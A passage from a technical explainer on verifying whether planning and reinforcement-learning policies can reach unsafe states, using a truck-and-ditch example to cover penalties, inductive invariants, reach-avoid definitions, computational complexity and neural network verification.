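A natural way to discourage crashes is to penalise them. In this example, the hill causes a slide with probability 0.1, steering and braking each end in the ditch with probability 0.5, and each attempt on the valley road succeeds with probability 0.5. Reaching the town *k* steps after the junction gives a reward of 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>, and ending in the ditch *k* steps after the junction gives a penalty of *c* × 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>.

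Through the valley, the truck arrives after two steps at the earliest, and each delay adds a step. The valley is therefore worth

0.5 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.25 × 0.9<sup>3</sup> + 0.125 × 0.9<sup>4</sup> + … ≈ 0.736.

On the hill, the truck gets across in one step with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it slides, and the driver should then steer, because steering can lead straight to the town while braking at best leads back to the junction. The hill is worth

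0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> − 0.5 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> × *c*) = 0.8505 − 0.0405*c*.

The two are equal when *c* is about 2.82. Below that, a learner that solves the problem perfectly takes the hill and puts the truck in the ditch on one trip in 20, even though a safe policy exists. Under this reward, enough saved time can outweigh a crash, whereas a safe policy must make a crash impossible.

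The rarer the slides, the larger the penalty has to be. If the hill causes a slide once in 100 crossings, *c* has to exceed about 39, and if it causes one in 1,000, *c* has to exceed about 400. Whoever sets the penalty must therefore know roughly how rare the slides are, although the definition of a safe policy depends only on whether they can happen. A very large penalty also has a drawback, because if the valley road were closed, any *c* above 21 would give the hill route a negative value and the best policy would be to wait at the depot forever.

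A large enough penalty makes the safe policy the best one in this model, but training may not find the best policy. Suppose slides occur once in 1,000 crossings and half of them end in the ditch. A learner that takes the hill 1,000 times then has a 61 percent chance of never entering the ditch. If it never does, the penalty has not affected any of its scores, however large the penalty is. A neural network adds further errors because it estimates scores for states it never visited.

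In experiments, training with a penalty reduces safety violations but does not eliminate them. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) compares ways of training a network to drive a simulated racing car. A network trained by imitation alone broke the safety constraints in 15 percent of episodes. The proposed method alternates imitation with steps that pull the network's actions towards permitted ones. It reduced violations to 1 percent of episodes, about a sixth of the rate with the best penalty. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only the states used in training, and the racing task did not meet the conditions for that guarantee.

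The 26 neural teachers in the study by Putrich and colleagues were trained with Q-learning to maximise their expected reward for reaching the goal. Verification proved one of them unsafe and four safe. Simulation found unsafe runs in 18 of the 21 that verification had not settled, leaving three undecided. In eight of the 19 unsafe policies, fewer than 1 percent of simulated runs failed, so someone could easily watch a hundred runs without seeing a failure.

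### General policies that recognise dead ends

Other researchers learn explicit rules, including rules about what to avoid. A general policy is meant to solve every instance of a problem, such as block-stacking with any number of blocks. In *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains*, Hofmann and Geffner learn such policies from a few small instances.

Their method first finds all the dead ends in the training instances, in the same sense as for PRP. It marks every state with no path to the goal, removes every action that could lead to a marked state, and repeats until nothing changes. In the road example, this removes steering, braking and the hill, the same three actions that PRP forbids.

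The method then searches for the simplest set of features that distinguishes dead ends from other states and useful moves from the rest. A feature is a property defined in every instance, such as the distance to the goal. The result is a set of rules and a set of constraints. The policy may take an action if at least one of its outcomes matches a rule and none matches a constraint.

In one problem, an acrobat has to reach the far end of a beam, and the only ladder is at the near end. Walking along the beam risks a fall, while jumping is faster but risks a broken leg, after which the acrobat can no longer move. The learned policy uses three features: the distance to the goal, whether the acrobat is on the beam, and whether a leg is broken. Its rules are to get closer to the goal when on the beam, and to climb the ladder or move towards it when on the ground. Jumping also brings the acrobat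 closer, but it can leave the acrobat on the ground with a broken leg, which a constraint forbids, so the policy never jumps.

The rules come from the all-outcomes determinization, as in PRP. They still work when an action has a different outcome than planned, because the new state is the starting state of another instance that the policy should also solve. This argument fails only if the new state is a dead end, which is why the policy needs the constraints.

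The learned policies solved every test instance in 7 of 12 domains. Three of the other five domains involve flat tyres, and in two of those, describing bad moves instead of bad states was enough to solve every instance. In the three domains still unsolved, the main obstacle was that the search for features became too large.

The learning program accepts a policy for an instance after ten successful simulated runs, which do not prove that the policy is correct. A policy that fails on one trip in 20, like the hill policy above, would pass this test about 60 percent of the time. For several domains, including the acrobat's, Hofmann and Geffner therefore proved by hand that the learned policy solves every solvable instance. Each proof shows that the policy never enters a dead end, always has an action available until it reaches the goal, and always has at least one outcome that makes progress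 by some fixed measure. Such proofs are feasible because the policies consist of a few readable rules.

*Learning General Policies for Partially Observable Deterministic (POD) Planning* (Kalra, 2026) extended the method to problems in which the agent must use sensors to discover hidden facts. The policies solved all the instances in five of seven domains, although in one of the five the training set contained every instance. For deterministic problems, *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) replaces the computationally demanding search for rules with examples from a planner. Geffner and Bonet (2026) explain in *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan* that when a policy learned this way reaches a dead end, the program finds the first move responsible, marks it as bad, and adds features that distinguish it from the good moves. This corrects the failures that occur in testing,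 but they note that correctness for the whole class of problems can only sometimes be shown.

In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) also automated the proof. They had a large language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, write both a program that produces a plan for any instance and a proof that the plan always works. The proof checker Lean accepted the proofs for 12 of 13 domains. People still had to specify which instances the program should cover and which facts hold in every state. The domains are deterministic, so each plan has only one run from its starting state, whereas a proof for a non-deterministic domain would have to cover every possible outcome of each action.

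## How asking whether a plan exists differs from asking whether a policy is safe

In a non-deterministic problem, the agent's actions and the environment's outcomes together determine what happens. To ask about success or failure, we have to specify whether we mean some or every choice of actions, and some or every possible outcome. This gives four questions that are easy to confuse. In the table, ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every".

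| Name | Question | Form | Answer for the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak planning | Can some actions, with some outcomes, reach the goal? | ∃ policy ∃ run | yes, over the hill with luck |
| Guaranteed planning | Can some policy reach the goal despite all outcomes? | ∃ policy ∀ fair run | yes, through the valley |
| Policy verification | Does this policy have a run to an unsafe state? | ∃ run | yes for the hill policy, no for the valley policy |
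| Safe-policy existence | Can some policy avoid unsafe states despite all outcomes? | ∃ policy ∀ run | yes, for example by waiting |

Weak planning, guaranteed planning and safe-policy existence are questions about whether a suitable plan or policy exists, so their answers depend only on the planning problem. In policy verification, the question is whether a given policy is safe, so the answer also depends on that policy.

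These distinctions mostly disappear in a classical problem, because each policy has a single run. "Some run" and "every run" then mean the same thing, and following a policy once is enough to check it.

When the starting state is uncertain, the problem must also specify whether a policy has to work from at least one permitted start or from all of them. *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties* (2024), which represents starting conditions as probability distributions, distinguishes these as the existential and universal versions. Policy verification is universal in this sense.

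### What makes a policy unsafe

Schubert and Höller define safety by means of a reach-avoid property, which consists of three conditions on states: a starting condition φ<sub>0</sub>, an unsafety condition φ<sub>u</sub> and a goal condition φ<sub>g</sub>. For the truck these are being at the depot, being in the ditch and being in the town. A policy π is unsafe if there is a sequence of states *s*<sub>0</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*n*</sub> such that

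- *s*<sub>0</sub> satisfies φ<sub>0</sub>,
- *s*<sub>*i*+1</sub> is in T(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, π(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>)) for every *i* < *n*,
- no *s*<sub>*i*</sub> with *i* < *n* satisfies φ<sub>g</sub>, and
- *s*<sub>*n*</sub> satisfies φ<sub>u</sub>.

A policy is unsafe if its policy graph contains a path from a starting state to an unsafe state that does not pass through the goal, and it is safe otherwise.

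Despite the name, a policy can satisfy a reach-avoid property without reaching the goal. Schubert and Höller also write the property in temporal logic, using the "weak until" operator. The formula requires that no unsafe state occurs until the goal does, but it allows the goal never to occur, so the waiting policy is safe.

Researchers who study control under random disturbances use the same term for a stronger requirement. In *VeRecycle* (2025), a reach-avoid specification sets a minimum probability of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state. Suppose again that one crossing in ten ends in a slide and that steering fails half the time. The hill policy then reaches the town with probability 0.95. If the minimum is 0.9, the hill policy passes and the waiting policy fails, the opposite of the result under Schubert and Höller's definition.

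The third requirement in the list ends each run at the goal. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, justify this by how people train and use policies. Execution stops at the goal, so an unsafe state that occurs only afterwards is irrelevant in practice. Training episodes also stop there, so although a neural network still produces an action for the goal state, training has not shaped that action. A verifier that let the run continue might report a crash that no real trip could include. If the truck must drive on after a delivery, the modeller has chosen the wrong goal.

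Vinzent and Hoffmann implement this by adding "not at the goal" to the guard of every operator and to the unsafety condition. Their definition differs from Schubert and Höller's when a state is both a goal and unsafe. If broken packages count as unsafe and a package breaks just as the truck enters the town, the policy is unsafe under Schubert and Höller's definition but not under Vinzent and Hoffmann's.

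Runs can also end because the policy selects an impossible action. Vinzent and Hoffmann tested a network trained on the sliding-tile puzzle and found that it was safe when it could select impossible moves, which ended the run, but unsafe when they restricted it to applicable moves. The second test also ended runs at the goal, but that can only remove unsafe runs. The network must therefore have been safe in the first test only because impossible moves ended its runs before they reached an unsafe state.

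### Safety in the road example

The hill policy is unsafe because of the run depot, drive, junction, hill, slide, steer, ditch.

Under the valley policy, the truck can only ever be at the depot, the junction, the valley road or the town. It drives from the depot to the junction and then to the valley road, where driving on either takes it to the town or leaves it where it is. These four states form an inductive invariant, which is a set that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that no step of the policy leaves. Therefore, no run reaches the ditch.

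The same invariant works for all four policies that take the valley at the junction, whatever they do at the depot or in a slide. Two more policies wait at the depot and would take the hill if they reached the junction. For them, the depot alone is an invariant. Six of the eight policies are therefore safe when started at the depot, but only two of the six reach the town.

Whether a policy is safe depends on which states the truck might start in. If it might also start at the junction, the two policies that wait at the depot but take the hill at the junction would become unsafe, leaving four safe policies. If it might start in a slide, none of the eight would be safe.

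### Why neither answer settles the other

In the road example, the town is reachable, the hill policy is unsafe, and the valley policy is safe. If a rockfall blocks every entrance to the town, each outcome that used to lead there leaves the truck where it was, so no plan reaches the town any more. The rockfall changes the answers to both planning questions but not the safety of either policy, because the hill policy can still put the truck in the ditch and the valley policy still can't.

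Even a policy that is certain to reach its goal may be unsafe. In the bridge problem from the first section, a state is unsafe if the truck is on the bridge with too heavy a load. If the model lets an overloaded truck drive off the other end, a policy could deliver every package and still pass through an unsafe state on every trip. This cannot happen in the road example, but only because there is no way out of the ditch.

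Policy verification and safe-policy existence are more closely related. If a given policy is safe, then a safe policy exists, and if no safe policy exists, the given one must be unsafe. An unsafe policy, however, leaves open whether a safe one exists. Jain and colleagues express the difference with two functions. The value V<sup>π</sup>(*s*) is 1 if the policy π can reach an unsafe state from *s*, and 0 otherwise:

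- V<sup>π</sup>(*s*) = 1 if *s* is unsafe,
- V<sup>π</sup>(*s*) = 0 if *s* is a goal state, and
- V<sup>π</sup>(*s*) = max V<sup>π</sup>(*s′*) over all *s′* in T(*s*, π(*s*)) in every other case.

The maximum stands for the worst outcome. When a policy loops, the last line can define a state's value in terms of itself. For example, under the waiting policy, the depot's value depends only on itself. The computation therefore starts with 0 everywhere except in the unsafe states and updates the values until they stop changing.

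The best possible value is V\*(*s*) = min V<sup>π</sup>(*s*) over all policies π. Verifying a policy requires only a maximum over outcomes, while deciding whether a safe policy exists also requires a minimum over policies. For the hill policy at the depot, V<sup>π</sup> is 1 and V\* is 0, so another policy would have avoided the danger. In a slide, both are 1, so no policy can avoid it.

### Looking for a crash as a planning problem

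Once the policy is fixed, the agent has no choices left, and only the starting state and the outcome of each action can vary. Searching for an unsafe run is therefore a planning problem in which outcomes serve as actions and unsafe states serve as goals. Under the hill policy, this problem has two options at the junction, "get across" and "slide", and two more in a slide, "recover" and "go into the ditch". The shortest plan is to arrive at the junction, slide, and go into the ditch.

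PRP's determinization also treats outcomes as choices. This makes a planner too optimistic, but it is exact for a verifier, because an unsafe run only has to be possible and every plan in this reversed problem is a run that the environment permits.

Fairness doesn't rule out any of these unsafe runs, because it restricts what happens when an action repeats forever, and an unsafe run ends after finitely many steps. Schmalz and Jain make the same point by imagining an opponent who picks the outcomes and wants to cause a crash. Such an opponent would never choose to loop forever.

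Looking for errors is a form of planning, so planning techniques can help. Kupferschmid, Hoffmann and colleagues (2006), in *Adapting an AI Planning Heuristic for Directed Model Checking*, transferred a heuristic from classical planning to UPPAAL, a tool that checks models of systems with timing constraints. The heuristic estimates the distance to an error by solving a simplified problem in which every variable keeps all the values it has ever had. Suppose a counter starts at 0, and the only step applies when the counter is 0 and adds 1. The real counter stops at 1, but the simplified counter holds both 0 and 1 after the first step, so the step applies again and produces 2.

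The simplified problem can therefore contain errors that the real system does not, but if it has no path to an error, neither does the real system. In two case studies from an industrial project, searches with this heuristic examined far fewer states and found error paths orders of magnitude shorter than those from depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before trying another. Short paths are useful because a person has to read them to find out what went wrong. These systems had no separate learned policy, but the search problem was likewise to find a sequence of permitted steps that ends in an error.

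### Evidence for danger and evidence for safety

Proving that a policy is safe means proving that the reversed planning problem has no solution. One three-step run is enough to show that the hill policy is unsafe, and anyone can check each step against the policy and the transition function. But no single run of the valley policy shows that it is safe, because another run might go differently. Kupferschmid and colleagues point out that a search may find an error after exploring a small fraction of the states, but it has to account for all of them to prove that no error exists.

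Planning researchers had the same difficulty with problems that have no plan. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018), in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, note that checking a plan is simple, but people had to trust a planner blindly when it reported that no plan existed. The first international competition on proving unsolvability addressed this with a rule that disqualified a planner from a group of problems if it wrongly reported any of them as unsolvable.

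A year earlier, the same researchers had developed a better kind of evidence in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017). A certificate is a set of states that contains the starting state and no goal state, and that no action can leave. If such a set exists, there is no plan, because reaching a goal would require leaving the set. Every problem without a plan has a certificate, since the set of all its reachable states meets these conditions.

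For a given policy, it is enough to replace "goal state" with "unsafe state" and consider only the actions the policy selects, with all their outcomes. The certificate then becomes an inductive invariant. A policy is therefore safe exactly when it has an inductive invariant, so evidence exists whether the policy is safe or unsafe.

An invariant may contain states that the policy never enters, which is useful because a larger set may have a shorter description. In the version of the truck model with 100 fuel levels and ten packages, suppose the policy takes the valley whatever the fuel level and load. The condition "neither in a slide nor in the ditch" is then an invariant. It covers about 113 billion of the 169 billion states, including many that no trip could produce, but checking it only requires checking how the truck's place changes.

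A candidate invariant can also be too large. The set of all states except the ditch contains the depot and no unsafe state. But if the valley policy's entry for the slide is to steer, this set is not an invariant, because steering could lead from the slide into the ditch. The policy is still safe, so a failed attempt at a proof does not show that a policy is unsafe. Showing that requires a run that reaches an unsafe state.

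Eventually reaching a goal is a liveness property. Bloem, Egly and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications*, distinguish liveness properties, which require that good things eventually happen, from safety properties, which require that bad things never happen. No finite run can refute the claim that the valley policy eventually reaches the town, because even after 50 delays the truck may arrive on the next attempt. A deadline turns the claim into a safety property. If the truck must reach the town within ten steps, a run with eight delays on the valley road is a counterexample.

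### Model checking and synthesis

Computer scientists make a similar distinction between checking a system and constructing one. Model checking determines whether a finished system can ever violate a specification, whereas synthesis constructs a system that satisfies the specification, starting from the specification alone. The system corresponds to the policy, and its inputs correspond to the outcomes.

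Bloem and colleagues describe model checking as an exhaustive search for inputs that make the system violate its specification. Only the inputs are unknown, so the problem is whether some inputs cause a violation. In synthesis, the system is unknown too. They treat synthesis as a game in which one player controls the system's outputs and an opponent controls the inputs, and the first player needs a strategy that wins however the opponent plays. For every input there must be some suitable output, then for every next input another one, and so on. This alternation between "every" and "some" does not occur in model checking, and it affects how much computation is needed, as the next section explains.

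Planning in non-deterministic environments corresponds to reactive synthesis. *Towards a Unified View of AI Planning and Reactive Synthesis* derives this correspondence by treating planning with temporal logic goals as a two-player game. In *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis*, D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina include fairness as an assumption about the environment and show that strong cyclic policies are the right kind of solution when the environment is fair.

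Verification also involves construction, though. *Sciduction* (2012) lists inductive invariants among the things a verifier has to synthesise to complete a proof. A safety proof therefore also involves an existential question, but the verifier searches for a set of states and leaves the policy unchanged.

One algorithm can sometimes both find a policy and verify an existing one. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) describes a procedure that trains a control policy together with a certificate, a function whose properties prove that the policy meets a probabilistic reach-avoid requirement. When the certificate fails its check, the counterexample is used in further training, which changes both the policy and the certificate. To verify an existing policy, the user holds the policy fixed and trains only the certificate. If training fails when the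 policy can change, the user may still find a different policy that works, whereas a failure with the policy fixed shows only that this attempt produced no proof.

### Can avoidance be turned into goal-reaching?

One objection is that the two questions are the same. Computer Things' *Planning vs Model Checking* (2024), a newsletter essay on software tools, calls planning and model checking "mathematically the same thing". To find a plan that reaches P, one gives a model checker the property "P never happens", and the violation it reports is the plan. Conversely, if a planner looks for a violation of a property and fails to reach one, the property holds.

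A model checker's counterexample can serve as a plan when the search is for a single path, which is why searching for an unsafe run is a kind of planning. This does not extend to guaranteed planning. In the road example, if the model checker is given the property "the truck is never in the town", the shortest violation is a run in which the truck drives to the junction and gets across the hill. That run gives only a weak solution, meaning one that can reach the town but is not guaranteed to.

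Schmalz and Jain's construction is a more serious version of the objection, because it covers policies and all their outcomes. It turns any problem of avoiding unsafe states into one of reaching a goal. It adds an artificial goal *g* and changes the transition function as follows:

- T′(*s*, *a*) = T(*s*, *a*) ∪ {*g*} if *s* is not unsafe, and
- T′(*s*, *a*) = {*s*} if *s* is unsafe.

Every action outside the unsafe states thus gains *g* as another possible outcome, and the unsafe states become traps. In the original road example, the town and the ditch have no actions, so each first gets one that leaves the truck where it is. We can then think of *g* as someone calling off the trip, which may happen at any moment unless the truck is in the ditch.

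A policy that can enter the ditch is not a strong cyclic solution to the new problem, because *g* is unreachable from there. If a policy never enters the ditch, *g* is always among its possible outcomes, so under fairness it eventually reaches *g*. Schmalz and Jain conclude that the new problem has a policy that always reaches its goal exactly when the original problem has a policy that avoids the unsafe states. An ordinary planner such as PR2 could therefore find safe policies, but Schmalz and Jain didn't test this, partly because they would first have had to translate their models into another format.

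The construction thus connects the question of whether a safe policy exists with guaranteed planning. Of the truck's eight policies, the six safe ones are exactly the strong cyclic solutions to the new problem. A planner needs to find only one of them. It could return the waiting policy, since waiting at the depot can lead straight to *g* and otherwise changes nothing. That answer shows that the truck can stay out of the ditch, but it doesn't show whether the hill policy, which the driver may be using, is safe.

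The construction can be adapted to a given policy by first deleting every action the policy does not select. For the hill policy, this leaves driving at the depot, taking the hill at the junction and steering in a slide. Only one policy remains, so asking whether some policy is safe is now the same as asking whether this one is. The hill policy can enter the ditch, so the new problem has no strong cyclic solution, and the policy is unsafe.

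In this sense, verification is a special case of safe-policy existence in which each state offers the agent only one action. Deleting the actions the policy doesn't choose fixes the policy, so the planner has nothing left to plan. For the truck, this means crossing out a few rows of a table, but with a neural network and billions of states, someone first has to work out in which states the network selects each action. That is a large part of why verification is difficult.

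## How hard each question is to compute

How hard each question is to answer depends on the form of the model. If a computer can list every state and transition, verifying a policy and finding a safe one are both quick. If the model describes states with variables, there are usually too many states and transitions to list, and in the worst case finding a policy appears to be much harder than verifying one.

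### Graphs small enough to list

To verify a policy on a listed graph, a program starts from the permitted starting states, follows the arrows of the policy graph and marks every state it reaches. It follows each arrow at most once, so the time is at most proportional to the number of arrows. For the valley policy, it follows four arrows, marks four states and never reaches the ditch.

Deciding whether a safe policy exists means solving a two-player game, as in synthesis, which the environment wins if it reaches an unsafe state. *Generalised Reachability Games* (2026) notes that finding all the states from which a player can force such a win takes time linear in the number of edges, which here are the transitions. With a few million transitions, an ordinary computer can answer either question in seconds.

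The two questions still fall into different complexity classes. A complexity class groups problems by how the time or memory needed for the hardest inputs grows with input length. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a program can translate every other problem in the class into it with little computation, which makes it one of the class's hardest problems.

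The game is complete for P, and *A Compendium of Problems Complete for P* lists it as the alternating graph accessibility problem. Verification is complete for NL, a class inside P of problems that a program can solve with very little memory if it can guess. To find an unsafe run, the program guesses each outcome in turn and stores only the current state and the step count.

The difference matters in practice on computers with many processors. To verify a policy, the processors can work out which states lead to which within one step, then within two, four, eight and so on. A path of eight steps consists of two paths of four steps that meet at a midpoint, and the processors can try all midpoints at once. For a million states, 20 rounds are enough. The game has no single midpoint, because the states along the way depend on how each player responds to the other. The usual algorithm works backwards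 from the unsafe states, and may need the result for one state before it can compute the result for another. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, write that P-complete problems all appear to lack highly parallel solutions.

### Models described by variables

When variables describe the states, an algorithm that runs in time linear in the size of the graph can take time exponential in the length of the description. Both questions fall into higher complexity classes when input size is measured by the length of the description instead of the size of the graph.

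Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a classical plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the input's length, with no limit on time. A plan may have exponentially many steps, so it may not fit in that memory. To decide whether a plan of at most *N* steps leads from one state to another, Bylander's algorithm tries every state as a midpoint and checks each half the same way. It reuses memory between checks, so it stores only about log<sub>2</sub> *N* midpoints at a time.

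PSPACE limits memory but not time. For example, the models of Schmalz and Jain can have more than 10<sup>147</sup> states. A single state fits into 70 bytes, and Bylander's algorithm would need only about 100 kilobytes of memory, but it could take more than 10<sup>70,000</sup> steps.

Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any other problem in PSPACE by translating the instructions of an arbitrary program with limited memory into planning actions. A plan exists exactly when the program accepts its input. The result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

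Verifying an efficiently computable policy is PSPACE-complete too. A program can guess an unsafe run step by step, storing only the current state, a step counter and what it needs to compute the policy's next action. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that allowing guesses does not enlarge PSPACE, so verification is in PSPACE. To show that it is also PSPACE-hard, we can use a construction from *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998). The model has a single action, "compute", which carries out one step of a program with limited memory, and the policy repeats it. If the state in which the program accepts its input counts as unsafe, verifying the policy means determining whether the program accepts. Verification is therefore PSPACE-complete even when the policy is trivial and every action is deterministic.

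### Why alternating choices cost more

Finding a policy under full observation is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems that a program can solve in time exponential in a polynomial of the input's length. Littman (1997) proved this for probabilistic models in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, and the proof also covers non-deterministic ones. No algorithm can solve an EXPTIME-complete problem in polynomial time on every input. When Littman and colleagues wrote, researchers believed the same of PSPACE-complete problems but had not proved it.

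Exponential time is enough to find a policy because a program can write out the whole graph and run a polynomial-time planning algorithm on it. To show that some problems need that long, Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, used alternating machines, which are theoretical computers with two kinds of branching. At least one continuation of an "exists" branch has to succeed, while every continuation of a "for all" branch has to. Rintanen turned each "exists" branch into several deterministic actions for the agent to choose from, and each "for all" branch into one non-deterministic action whose outcome the environment chooses. A policy that is guaranteed to reach the goal exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. Alternating machines with polynomial memory can solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME, so finding a policy is as hard as any problem in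 EXPTIME.

Bylander's algorithm does not work for policies because it needs a single midpoint. A policy has to handle every outcome, so its runs form a tree and may be in different states halfway through. A program could instead explore the tree one branch at a time, storing only the current branch. This works if the branches are short, and Littman proved that the problem is merely PSPACE-complete when plans take a polynomial number of steps. But a branch can be exponentially long, which is too long to fit in polynomial memory.

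Deciding whether a safe policy exists is also EXPTIME-complete. Schmalz and Jain's construction from the previous section turns this problem into finding a strong cyclic policy, so it is no harder than that. Swapping the roles in Rintanen's translation shows that it is no easier either. The environment now controls the "exists" branches, the agent controls the "for all" branches, and acceptance is unsafe. A safe policy then exists exactly when the machine does not accept.

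If the agent cannot observe the whole state, it has to reason about the set of states it might be in. Ten true-or-false facts give 1,024 states but more than 10<sup>308</sup> sets of states. Rintanen gives the following complexity classes for finding a plan or policy from several possible starting states, and each problem is complete for its class.

| What the agent observes | Deterministic actions | Non-deterministic actions |
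|---|---|---|
| The whole state | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Part of the state | EXPSPACE | 2-EXPTIME |

EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, and 2-EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. Non-determinism does not change the complexity in the middle row, because an agent that observes nothing cannot react to outcomes.

The proofs for hidden information have to represent an exponentially large memory in a small model. Rintanen's models track only one memory cell, chosen at random and hidden from the agent. If a plan is wrong about any cell, it fails in the run that tracks that cell, so a guaranteed plan has to be right about all of them.

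Hidden information does not make verification harder in this way. The verifier can track the true state even if the policy can't, so it only has to store that state and the policy's memory. If that memory has polynomial size, verification stays in PSPACE.

### Is checking always easier than finding?

Littman and colleagues separately classified the complexity of checking a plan or policy and of finding one in probabilistic models. Checking means deciding whether a given plan or policy reaches the goal with a probability above some threshold, and finding means deciding whether there is one of limited size that does.

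| | Listed graph: check | Listed graph: find | Variables: check | Variables: find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of actions | PL | NP | PP | NP<sup>PP</sup> |
| Policy with loops | PL | NP | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Partly ordered plan, average over all orders | PP | NP | PP | NP<sup>PP</sup> |

NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. PP contains problems that ask whether more than half of a set of possibilities succeed, and PL contains the problems of this kind that can be solved with very little memory. NP<sup>PP</sup> contains problems that can be solved by guessing a candidate and then checking it with such a count. From smallest to largest, the classes are PL, P, NP, PP, NP<sup>PP</sup> and PSPACE, though some could turn out to be equal.

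For fixed sequences, checking is easier than finding, as expected, because finding involves guessing a sequence and then checking it. For policies with loops in models described by variables, finding a small policy is as hard as checking one. Checking already needs polynomial memory, which is also enough to go through all the small policies one by one. Finding a policy of any size is EXPTIME-complete only because some models need policies too large to fit in polynomial memory. Networks with a given layout and a fixed number of digits per weight can also be checked one by one, so deciding whether a safe one exists is in PSPACE, as is verifying a single network.

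On listed graphs, checking a partly ordered plan can be harder than finding one, the reverse of the expected result. Such a plan gives a set of steps and some constraints on their order. In an example about building a sand castle, the constraints permit six orders. Four succeed with probability 0.656 and two with probability 0.672, for an average of 0.661. Checking a plan means averaging over all its permitted orders, and with more steps their number can become very large. Finding a plan doesn't require the average. If the average is above the threshold, at least one order is too, so it is enough to search for a good fixed sequence.

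Similarly, a safe policy obviously exists in any model where the agent can wait harmlessly at the start, as the truck can at the depot. But adding the option to wait does not affect policies that never use it, so verifying such a policy is still PSPACE-complete. Someone looking for a safe policy can choose one that is easy to verify, while a verifier has to check the policy already in use.

A verifier that only checks whether a crash is possible avoids the counting that makes probabilistic checking hard. In one proof by Littman and colleagues, an action assigns random truth values to the variables of a logical formula and then tests the formula. Deciding whether the test succeeds more than half the time is PP-complete, but deciding whether it can succeed at all is NP-complete, because a single suitable set of values proves that it can. Deciding whether an unsafe run of limited length exists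 is also NP-complete, because the run itself is a short proof.

### What a neural network adds

A neural network quickly computes its action for any one state, so verifying a neural policy is still in PSPACE. Verification becomes difficult when there are too many states to check individually and the verifier has to reason about whole regions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the basic query for a single decision, which is whether any input in a given region produces an unwanted output.

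Recall the small network that chose between the roads according to the amount of ice, *x*. Its hidden neuron was *h* = max(0, *x* − 3), and it scored the hill at 5 − *h* and the valley at 3. Suppose the query is whether the truck ever takes the hill when *x* is between 6 and 10. There are two cases:

- The neuron outputs 0. This requires *x* ≤ 3, which is outside the region.
- The neuron outputs *x* − 3. The hill then scores 8 − *x*, which is at most 2, so the truck takes the valley.

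The answer is therefore no. With *k* such neurons, there can be up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> cases. Schmalz and Jain trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, which gives up to 2<sup>128</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>) cases, although many contradict each other and cannot occur.

Neurons of this type are called ReLUs, and the query is NP-complete for networks built from them. A yes answer can be checked in polynomial time given a short list of which neurons are positive, because fixing these leaves only linear equations and inequalities to solve. Marzari and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues (2017) with proving that the query is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

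A query of this kind covers one decision and does not model the environment. To check whether a policy can ever reach an unsafe state, the verifier must compute where each decision may lead and then query the network again for the resulting regions.

### When no algorithm is enough

All these results assume a finite number of states. If variables can grow without limit, both questions can become undecidable, meaning that no program answers them correctly for every model. Two whole-number counters are enough if actions can raise them, lower them and test whether they are zero, because such counters can simulate any computer program. If "the program has stopped" is the unsafe state, verifying the policy that runs the simulation means solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. *Computational Complexity in Automated Planning and Scheduling* (Rintanen, 2016) lists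 numeric state variables among the causes of unsolvability. However, the verifier can ignore an unlimited variable that affects neither the truck's actions nor its safety, such as a mileage counter.

Probabilities can also make a problem undecidable, even with finitely many states. Suppose the agent observes nothing and needs a sequence of actions that succeeds with probability at least, say, 0.9. Rintanen explains that this problem is undecidable because longer sequences may keep raising the probability, and there is no general limit on the length needed. If the agent must succeed with certainty, such a limit exists and the problem is decidable.

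### Why the classes predict running time poorly

A complexity class describes the hardest models of each size, which the proofs construct by encoding computer programs as planning problems. Models of trucks and factories rarely look like that. In block-stacking, for example, a planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Bylander showed that a slightly modified version of this problem belongs to a group of problems that can be solved in polynomial time, even though planning in general is PSPACE-complete. Finding the shortest block-stacking plan is NP-hard, so a small change to the question can affect the difficulty more than the size of the model does.

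The complexity classes also don't reflect how early an algorithm can stop. A verifier can stop at the first unsafe run, and a short loop that avoids all unsafe states is enough to show that a safe policy exists. Schmalz and Jain's best algorithms decided nearly all cases within a second because they could usually stop after exploring a small part of the graph. The linear-time game algorithm, by contrast, ran out of memory while listing the fail states.

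## Searching for an unsafe run of the policy

The simplest way to look for an unsafe run is to simulate the policy many times. Each simulation picks a permitted starting state, follows the policy, draws a random outcome after every action, and stops at a goal or an unsafe state. It also needs a step limit, because a run of the waiting policy would never end.

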